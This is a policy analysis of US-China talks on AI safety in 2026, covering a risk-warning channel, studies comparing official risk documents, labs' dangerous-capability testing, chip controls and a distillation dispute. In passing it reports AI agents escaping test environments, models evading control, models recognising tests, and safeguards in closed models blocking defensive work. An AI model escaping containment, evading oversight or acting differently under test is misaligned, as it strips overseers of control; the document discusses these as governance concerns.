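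Roytburg concluded that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy were not fully consistent. They conflict less than they appear to, because a warning channel does not limit what an American company may build. Trump could accept one and still refuse new rules. His remark about the Justice Department also fits the June order, which relies on prosecuting criminals.

However, the government can warn Beijing only about incidents it knows about, and Order 14409 does not require companies to report any. If a developer hid an AI agent's escape for a week, the government could not use the channel to warn Beijing about it during that time. Even a government that prefers light regulation may need some compulsory reporting to keep its side of the agreement.

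Trump claimed in his post that leaving AI alone was "China's position also". He was partly right, since neither government wants a pause. Curi and Caputo report that earlier that month the Chinese Foreign Ministry had criticised American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". But China already has binding rules for public AI services, and Xi used the same visit to repeat his call for human control.

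Bessent moved closer to Xi's language in November. In a speech on the 10th, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

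### Disagreement inside the United States

Some members of Congress see AI mainly as a contest with China. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of that contest, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article posted by Senator Jim Banks' office. Banks shared the concern that China was eroding America's lead.

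US legislators are also arguing over whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI. The law firm Pillsbury reports that California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. In June 2026 a bipartisan draft in Congress proposed a federal framework that would temporarily override some state AI laws. The Justice Department had already joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Companies reasonably complain about having to follow many different state laws. But if the federal government removes state rules and keeps its own voluntary, developers will have few binding duties specific to AI safety.

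The companies are divided. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also slowed his company's work. ABC News reports that Altman wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Both men then asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. Amodei suggested starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways for governments to verify each other's commitments. Trump said that month that "whoever wins with AI wins," and his administration flatly rejected the industry's calls to slow down.

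Amodei accepts part of Trump's argument. When he announced the slowdown, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. He and the administration disagree about whether the United States can risk slowing down before China agrees to do the same.

Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the greater danger is control of AI by a few companies and countries. When his staff tried to use closed American models against the July attack, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models and Hugging Face depends on open ones, so all three have a commercial interest in the debate. Still, Delangue's example suggests that stronger safeguards in American models do not always make their users safer.

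ABC News reported that public concern about an AI catastrophe was already growing before Xi's visit to Washington. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at what he considered reckless safety risks, and a senior safety researcher at the company estimated a 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans over the next decade.

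## Which risks appear in both countries' documents

Chinese and American officials both want AI to be safe, reliable and under human control. If they have the same dangers in mind, negotiators have a starting point, but if they share only a vocabulary, the two governments could sign a joint statement with different ideas of what they had promised. Two recent studies of official documents reach nearly contradictory conclusions about which is the case.

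### Forty-four documents, graded for overlap

Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, and read them in the original languages. The collection includes regulations, executive orders, technical standards and company papers, most of them from 2023 or later. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know how each country describes AI to a domestic audience.

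The researchers went through each document line by line and marked 430 passages on AI risks or ways of governing AI. They sorted the passages with categories adapted from the AGORA database and added two of their own: dangerous capabilities, and the use of AI to improve safety. Two of them then graded the overlap in each category. "Strong" means that most or all of the material showed the same understanding in both countries. "Moderate" means there was some shared understanding but with key differences, and "weak" means that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

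| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; convening companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Developing new rules and institutions; technical measures such as watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing; external auditing; licensing or registration |
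| Weak | Lack of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects and testbeds |

The two countries agree more about risks than about how to govern them. Only one of the eight risks has a weak grade, compared with five of the thirteen governance approaches. For instance, both countries worry that users know too little about AI systems, but they differ on who should disclose what.

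The strong grades are also for fairly uncontroversial topics. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure", and China's industry ministry uses the word in much the same way. Every government wants reliable software, so neither side has to concede anything to agree on this.

Many of the items graded moderate serve different purposes in the two countries' documents. American documents treat external auditing as an independent check on developers, while an Alibaba white paper suggests outside testers for companies that lack the capacity to test their own models. On registration, Biden's order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, while China's system covers services of any size that could sway public opinion.

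### How dangerous capabilities came to be "moderate"

The category of dangerous capabilities matters most for the talks between Washington and Beijing. It includes cyberattacks, persuasion, help with weapons, and an AI system's ability to act on its own or copy itself.

Siddiqui and colleagues found "quite strong overlap" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though American documents mention them more often. Biden's order called for an assessment of how much AI would help a weapon maker beyond what the internet already offers, and how much the same AI would help defenders. In China, a 2024 TC260 standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the passage. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, tested models for over 20 items, including hazardous chemicals, which it placed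 under "content security" alongside gambling and pornography.

The same model can get different results under these approaches. A model that refuses every direct question about nerve agents would do well on a content test, but it might still fail an American-style test if it could guide a patient user through the work in steps that look harmless.

On cyberattacks, Biden's order covered AI that attacks autonomously, while TC260 covered AI that writes malware. A separate US order on foreign investment aimed to deny better cyber capabilities to "countries of concern", which in practice means China. Both countries fear AI-enabled hacking partly because each fears being hacked by the other.

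The documents overlapped less on the remaining threats. OpenAI's safety policy listed persuasion as a danger, but Chinese documents barely recognised it. Chinese regulators have nonetheless long worried about algorithms that can mobilise the public. The researchers found some Chinese concern about self-replication and escape from human control, but far more discussion of both in the United States.

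"Moderate" is an average of quite different results. If the risks had been graded separately, weapons might have been rated strong and persuasion weak, which would have been more useful to a negotiator deciding where to begin.

The researchers recommended that the two governments discuss tests for security-relevant capabilities and ways to keep advanced models from non-state actors. They would leave reliability and robustness to standards bodies, and the labelling of AI-generated content to industry. They also cautioned that the areas of common ground are not necessarily where dialogue would be most valuable.

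### Weaknesses in the grading

The sample has about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, but the passage counts are closer, with 241 Chinese and 189 American. The difference in who wrote them matters more. Companies wrote 115 of the Chinese passages but only 22 of the American ones, while the federal executive branch wrote 161 of the American ones. Many comparisons therefore compare a Chinese company's white paper with a US government text. On robustness (whether a system keeps working in unusual or hostile conditions), the American definition comes from NIST, while the Chinese evidence comes from Alibaba and an industry white paper, which are weak evidence of the Chinese government's views.

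The two coders worked independently and then discussed their differences, which is a sensible procedure. But the researchers did not calculate how often the coders agreed, so readers can't tell whether a "moderate" rating was clear-cut or a compromise.

The grade for privacy is probably the least secure. Siddiqui and colleagues discussed only the strong and moderate overlaps, so readers cannot see the evidence for the weak ones. The comparison also omits China's main privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law, so it can't show much about privacy. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledged that they may have missed common ground in laws like this one, which are not specifically about AI.

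### Which grades survive in 2026

The biggest problem with this comparison is that Trump has since revoked Biden's order, which supplied much of the American evidence. The grades for user information and reliability are least affected, because their American evidence comes from a NIST framework published nine months before the order. China's 2025 standard for generative AI also covers reliability, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

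The strong grade for using AI to improve safety also still holds. China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to endorse using AI for cyber defence, and the US Treasury worked with banks on Mythos for the same purpose.

The moderate grade for agreement on licensing or registration no longer holds at the US federal level, because the American reporting requirement ended with Biden's executive order while China's filing system continues. Agreement on bias also looks weaker now that the US Justice Department is opposing Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems in court.

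The US government intervenes more in practice than these texts suggest. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cited national security in ordering the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions. The same month it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly because of cyber risks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

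The two countries' documents have changed most on dangerous capabilities. In February 2025 China's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260's Framework 2.0 then restored the concern about weapons, which the earlier standard had dropped. In the United States, a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, help with weapons, and models that evade control. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

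Zhang and colleagues see an emerging global consensus in these texts, and the threats named in them do now match closely. But the Chinese framework is advisory and the American laws come from individual states, so neither country's texts are binding national rules yet.

Since 2024, China and the United States have nearly reversed in how much attention their documents give to loss of control. China's TC260 now covers the risk at length, while Trump's June order omits it.

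| Risk | Chinese texts | American texts | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | TC260's Framework 2.0 | State laws; voluntary federal testing for biological and chemical risks | Yes |
| AI-enabled cyberattacks | TC260's standards; warnings from the state security minister | Order of June 2026; state laws | Yes, but each also fears the other |
| Loss of control | TC260's Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | State laws; on Bessent's agenda for talks, but not in the June order | Increasingly |
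| Mass persuasion | Filing rules for services that can sway opinion | Some companies' safety policies | In part |
| Forbidden political content | Binding rules | No equivalent | No |
| Loss of access to advanced chips | TC260's Framework 3.0 | Washington imposes the controls | No |
| China taking the lead in AI | A national goal | Bessent's "biggest risk" | No |

For the last two risks, better definitions wouldn't help, because each side sees the other as the source of the danger. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank in Washington, goes further and argues that the most significant risks of Chinese AI come from China's political system. Beijing could never endorse that as a shared concern.

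### Do "safety" and *anquan* mean the same thing?

A second study counted words instead of grading passages. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used official texts from the United States, China and the European Union dating from 2023 to 2025. A program moved through each set of texts in windows of 15 terms and recorded which terms appeared together. It then scored each pair by how much more often they met than chance would predict:

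$$\text{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log_2\dfrac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

Here *P(x)* is the share of windows that contain term *x*, and *P(x,y)* is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means they always appear together.

The researchers linked associated terms into a network for each jurisdiction and measured each term's position in two ways. Degree centrality is the share of other terms that a term is linked to, and they took it as a sign of what policy is about. Eigenvector centrality is high for terms linked to other well-connected terms, and they took it as a sign of how policy is carried out.

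| Measure | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | Risk (0.388) | *Anquan* (0.286) | High risk (0.367) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | Education (0.437) | Generation or synthesis of content (0.484) | Conformity assessment (0.455) |
| Terms closest to "safety" or *anquan* | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) | Health (0.517), security (0.319) |

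Guo and Zhang concluded that the three governments use the same words for different things. In their account, the United States treats AI as a system to make more reliable, the European Union as a product to certify, and China as infrastructure to keep stable to maintain social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that technical adjustments alone cannot overcome it.

The American result is much weaker than the scores suggest. Because the window moves one term at a time, a single mention of a word falls into exactly 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in 15 windows of the American texts, so each word occurs only once. One sentence listing both words beside "safety" could have produced the finding. The Chinese result is better supported, since "stability" appears in 135 windows and must therefore occur at least nine times.

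The researchers also describe *anquan* as a "super-node" that connects technical terms with political ones, but the figures in their appendix offer little support for this. "Safety" has the same degree centrality, 0.286, in the American and European networks. *Anquan* also scores only 0.051 for betweenness, a measure of how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others, while "research and development" scores 0.298.

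The results here also depend on which texts were chosen. Words for labelling rank high in the Chinese network, probably because China issued detailed rules on labelling AI-generated content in 2025. The American texts include Biden's order, so this study, too, partly describes a policy that has ended.

The two studies disagree most directly about reliability. Siddiqui and colleagues count it as one of the two risks on which the countries agree most, while Guo and Zhang treat it as part of what makes the American idea of safety different from the Chinese one. Both could be right about the texts, because a Chinese ministry can define reliability much as NIST does even if Chinese leaders think first of stability when they speak of *anquan*.

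They differ more on what this means for cooperation. CAICT groups hazardous chemicals with gambling, which supports Guo and Zhang's view that institutions turn the same danger into different administrative tasks. But two regulators can classify a danger differently and still run the same test for it. Talks about whether a model can help someone culture a pathogen therefore have a better chance of success than talks about "AI safety" in general, which are likely to run into the problem Guo and Zhang describe.

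### What the leading laboratories test for

Companies' published tests are a better guide to practice than policy documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, compared nine companies in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. It found a wide gap on dangerous capabilities between the leading American companies and the Chinese ones.

| Company and model | Biological and chemical risks | Cyber risks |
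|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Eleven outside specialists and other tests, including evasion of DNA-synthesis screening | Hacking challenges; exploits for Firefox; external test by the UK's AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Virology and laboratory troubleshooting; external tests | Simulated networks; search for flaws in widely used software; external tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Expert-designed attack scenarios; external tests | Simulated multi-stage attacks; external tests |
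| Meta, Muse Spark | Laboratory knowledge and agent tasks | Hacking challenges and social engineering |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Question sets on biology and chemistry | Two benchmarks |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One benchmark score, not presented as a risk test |
| DeepSeek V4; Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | Nothing published | Nothing published |

Anthropic and Z.ai use the same benchmark, CyberGym, for different purposes. It measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic uses it to judge how dangerous a model might be, while Z.ai reported its single score, 43.2 percent, as an achievement.

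Some companies outside China also fell short. The French company Mistral published nothing on these risks either, and reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing. On risk assessment overall, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, xAI a D-, and all three Chinese companies an F. Even the highest-scoring companies mostly lacked independent reviews of their evaluations.

These grades measure what companies disclose, which may be less than what they do. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills without publishing the results. They also cite a survey by the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. Chinese companies have less reason to publish because no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses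 frontier risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted, however, that Z.ai was sharing more about its risk assessment.

China has the expertise to assess severe AI risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Concordia AI also tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. This work is close to Western practice, but it comes from research organisations rather than the companies that release China's most widely used models.

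CAICT's tests have moved some way in the same direction. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 CAICT tested 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated two high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model, which is close to the American question of how much AI helps an attacker. But CAICT anonymized most of its results. It also still uses the older idea of safety as control of content. In another test, with Ant Group, it found that 6 percent of a DeepSeek model's reasoning involved "sensitive categories", and labelled this a "content security" risk.

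### What would show agreement in substance

China and the United States could find out whether they agree on AI risks by testing the same open-weight models, which neither would have to share secrets to do. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2, including on cyber tasks, and CAICT has tested earlier models from the same company. If both bodies tested one model for the same abilities and largely agreed on which were dangerous, that would be much stronger evidence of agreement than any shared vocabulary. CAICT would have to name the models it tests, and CAISI would have to publish more about dangerous abilities and focus less on how far Chinese models trail American ones.

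The two governments would also need to agree on what happens after a bad result. Each has shown that it will hold back a model, but for different reasons. China can keep a public service off the market because of the content it produces, including political content. The United States has restricted models mainly because of their hacking abilities. Neither has publicly committed to stopping the release of a model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon or that resists being shut down.

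A Chinese requirement to test for catastrophic risks before release, which Zhang and colleagues recommend, would therefore be informative, as would a federal American rule that covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks. Both would have to apply to open-weight models. GLM-5.2 came out without a published safety framework, and the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly did not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

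## Whether competing powers can talk usefully about AI safety

Sceptics in Washington and Beijing have each concluded, for nearly opposite reasons, that discussing the dangers of AI would do their own government more harm than good, even if both governments fear the same dangers. Advocates of talks mostly accept that the rivalry will continue, and argue that officials can keep a few technical subjects apart from it.

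### Why some Americans think talks favour China

American sceptics point to the small US lead. If it is only the few months that Bessent estimated, one long delay could wipe it out, and even talks that never produce an agreement could cause delays. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, summarises the sceptics' view that Beijing has reason to concede very little and let negotiations drag on, since this postpones changes to the status quo.

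In November 2026 Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back some chip restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If officials hold back restrictions to protect a trade truce, they may also do so to protect a safety dialogue.

Sceptics also worry about leaks, because knowledge about safety often helps developers build better models. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research and later made chatbots far more useful. A detailed test for biological risk can also show an outsider which laboratory steps a model can explain.

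The last worry is that only the American side would keep its promises. American companies face courts, a free press and employees who resign in protest, so a broken promise would probably come to light. Outsiders would find it much harder to check a Chinese laboratory. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

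### Why some in China see containment

The simplest reason for Chinese suspicion of proposals to slow AI development is that the best models would still be American if both countries stopped training larger ones tomorrow. Kimmel thinks Beijing may see such deals as a covert way to contain China's rise. One proposal Kimmel describes is Plan A, under which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029.

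Some American proposals give Chinese sceptics grounds for their doubts. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report that Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants safety agreements that would probably place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. McGuire also wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. He would handle the two separately, but a Chinese official could easily see them as one policy.

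The handling of Mythos is probably the best evidence for the Chinese sceptics. Anthropic gave selected partners access to the model so they could repair flaws in their software. By July 2026 the programme had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Washington has an obvious reason to approve of that refusal, since the model could also be used to find flaws to attack. But Chinese banks and hospitals use much of the same software as American ones, so a sceptic in Beijing can fairly ask why, if criminal hacking is a shared danger, only one side's friends got help with it.

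In a November 2026 editorial, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China, but still called for more dialogue to prevent misuse.

### The case for narrow talks

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want technical experts from each side to meet regularly. Each side would describe how it tests models for three dangers (offensive hacking, help with weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure) and what it does to reduce them. Neither would adopt a safeguard in return for the other doing so, an approach they call "parallel" action, borrowing Matt Sheehan's term.

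Talks about AI safety can be useful without trust because each side acts for its own reasons. Suppose Chinese engineers learn a better way to stop an AI agent from leaving its test environment. They would want to use it, and that would make Americans safer even if Beijing had promised nothing.

This answers much of the worry about broken promises, because it doesn't require any promises. It also partly meets the Chinese objection, because nobody asks China to slow down. It does less to prevent leaks, which depend on what the experts reveal. They could limit the risk by sharing general lessons, such as how to notice that a model has recognised a test, and withholding the test questions.

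However, narrow talks would not address the race itself. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants the two governments to define "red lines" around cyber operations, biosecurity and the theft of models, among other things. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for the next phase and that limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides have built some confidence. If the main danger is that competition pushes companies to release models too early, an exchange of good practice may not help soon enough.

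MacCarthy and Schonander also want the talks to exclude export controls, pressure on open models and Chinese access to American models. The disputes of autumn 2026 show how hard it would be to exclude them.

### Chips and rented computing power

Developers train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones, and the United States bans sales of the most advanced chips to China. AsiaOne reports that the best chip Chinese companies may buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent said that few had ordered it because China was trying to build its own chips.

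Until November 2026, US export controls restricted the shipment of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in data centres elsewhere, such as Malaysia. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap, effective immediately. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must now identify their end users, according to ABC News. Sellers also need additional licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk of diversion. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

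The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, and the rule appeared three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

China's foreign ministry called U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion" that went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry mentioned the AI talks in its statement.

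Supporters of chip controls can argue that a longer American lead improves safety by giving defenders more time. But the controls also give Beijing more reason to treat any American safety proposal as part of the effort to preserve that lead. Both effects are probably real, but nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger.

### The distillation dispute

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model picks up some of the strong model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Many developers distill their own models, but American companies' terms of use forbid rivals from distilling theirs.

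On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their models on the output of other companies' models. The agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the companies have extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, since late 2024. It says they got round geographic blocks through a grey market of resellers and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. It also says that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Anthropic's Fable 5, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of the practice. The agencies advised American companies to share intelligence and to subtly alter the answers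 they give to suspected copiers.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures against any sanctions, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). In July the ministry had claimed that many American companies distilled Chinese models too.

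Distillation may well be common, but the ministry's reply does not explain why a company would need disguised accounts to do it. Chen and Li, who write for the state-run *Global Times*, objected that the agencies offered no evidence. The advisory does list particular models and methods, although some details are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet the list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have conflated several versions of DeepSeek's models. Although the error doesn't clear DeepSeek, it is a reason for caution about the agencies' broadest claim, that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy.

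To American sceptics, the affair shows what Chinese companies do with any access they get, while Chinese sceptics see it as a pretext for sanctions. Bessent had threatened sanctions in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese open-model company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation. The response had instead consisted of procurement bans and technical defences by American companies.

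### Open models and China's own export controls

The two governments disagree less about open models than their rhetoric suggests. Bessent complains that Chinese models have no guardrails, but in September he also told Congress that the United States needs more open-source models of its own (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Much of the dispute is over whose models the world will build on. Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many different models, showing that Chinese models had led American ones there for 19 straight weeks by early September. Those figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they are a poor measure of total use.

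The safety problem is real whichever country wins. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, points to the limits of developer-controlled safeguards, which anyone who downloads a model can remove. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after a release, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious one, because few individuals own enough to run the largest models.

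MacCarthy and Schonander think the two countries should work together on how to secure open models, because neither has solved the problem. They advise Washington not to press China to stop releasing them, because Beijing would see that as an attack on its competitiveness. This is sensible diplomacy, but it rules out pressing China for the most reliable safeguard. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the surest way to keep it from terrorists is not to publish it.

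On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own, in a draft that would add 40 technologies to its control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on key sensitive national data, and behind AI agents that serve defence or core government work (Global Times, 2026, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*). China officially describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country (Yicai Global, 2026, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*). The controls would not cover some digital services (EconoTimes, 2026, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*) or technology already public through open-source releases, AsiaOne reported in October.

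Chinese open models could therefore keep spreading while Beijing protected what it considers most sensitive. The draft makes it harder for China to object to export controls in principle, but China can still object to the reach of the American rule, which restricts what companies in Malaysia or Brazil may buy.

Export controls could also hinder safety work directly if experts needed a licence to discuss how a restricted model behaves. Even allies have begun to have trouble cooperating on safety testing. Chen and Li cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model for testing before release, and that some in the British government feared companies were going along with American protectionism.

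### What thirteen experts thought

As a fellow at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, Kimmel polled 13 people before the September 2026 summit. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial talks about it. They rated twelve possible topics for a government dialogue from 1 to 5, first for feasibility (the chance of meaningful progress) and then for value (how much the topic matters for reducing serious risks).

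Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they differed on whether it would work. The former officials rated only two of the twelve topics above 50 percent for feasibility (presumably the midpoint of the scale): nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The AI safety group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

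- the risk that current or near-future models will help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk.

Only nuclear risk is both in the combined top four and among the topics that the officials with experience of negotiating with China thought feasible. The officials thought the other three leading topics had no better than an even chance of progress, so those topics ranked highly because of their value or the other group's optimism. The officials also thought repairing open-source software was feasible, but it did not reach the combined top four.

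With so few respondents, small differences in rank mean almost nothing. If one former official had changed a rating by two points, the group's average would have moved by nearly 0.3. Kimmel also found the respondents through professional contacts and referrals. The officials were all American, so the poll can't show what Chinese negotiators would accept. The gap between the two groups is more interesting because it appeared on nearly every topic. The officials may be more realistic because they have watched talks collapse, or they may be applying habits from older disputes to a new subject.

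### The Cold War comparison

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety while preparing for war with each other. In 1962 American officials publicly described coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a warhead without authority, partly because they hoped Moscow would install similar ones. The two governments set up a hotline in 1963. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. The AI incident channel is meant to serve a similar purpose.

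The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits despite their hostility. Washington and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War. In May 1972, President Nixon travelled to Moscow to sign limits on missiles two weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. This is strong evidence that export controls alone need not ruin safety talks.

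Several things helped the two countries cooperate, and not all of them hold for AI.

| Condition | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China on AI |
|---|---|---|
| A shared fright | The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 | Partly: AI agents have escaped tests, but without a disaster that frightened both governments |
| Rough equality | By about 1970 | Disputed: the models are close, but China is well behind on chips |
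| A way to check | Satellites could count missile silos and submarines | Mostly missing |
| Safety measures that add no power | A lock does not make a bomb stronger | True of some measures only |
| Government ownership | Governments owned all the weapons | Private companies build the models, and anyone can download some of them |

The lack of a way to verify compliance is a serious obstacle to any limit on AI. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What Exactly Did China and the US Discuss on AI?"), a popular Chinese commentary, points out that inspectors and satellites can count warheads, while companies keep their models' inner workings secret. If a model caused an accident, the other country would have to rely on the developer's account of how bad it was. Inequality between the two countries is nearly as great a problem. Kimmel notes that China appears to be building up its nuclear forces to reach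 parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and considers this the better guide to how it will behave on AI.

But the hotline and the publicity about locks came years before the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity with the United States, and neither required counting weapons. The comparison therefore supports warnings and shared safety methods much more than it supports a treaty limiting how powerful models may become. It also suggests choosing methods that, like the locks, improve safety without adding capability. Repairing a flaw in widely used software protects both countries and gives neither a better model, whereas teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful to an army.

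### What would settle the dispute

China and the United States have already kept talking under some pressure. About two weeks after the distillation advisory, China's commerce ministry announced that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trump and Xi then met despite the new chip rule. This is only modest evidence against the view that rivals in an open trade dispute won't talk, because both leaders had tariffs to discuss and little to lose by meeting.

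Holding the AI dialogue inside the trade consultations gives trade officials a reason to protect it while they want a deal, but the dialogue could collapse if the deal does. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, with the future of their tariff truce still undecided.

A harder test would come if Washington put DeepSeek or Moonshot AI on the Entity List, or if Beijing carried out its threat of countermeasures. If the technical experts still met on the planned date, that would be good evidence that governments can separate safety from trade. If Beijing cancelled the meeting, as it did with military and climate talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, the sceptics' case would be much stronger.

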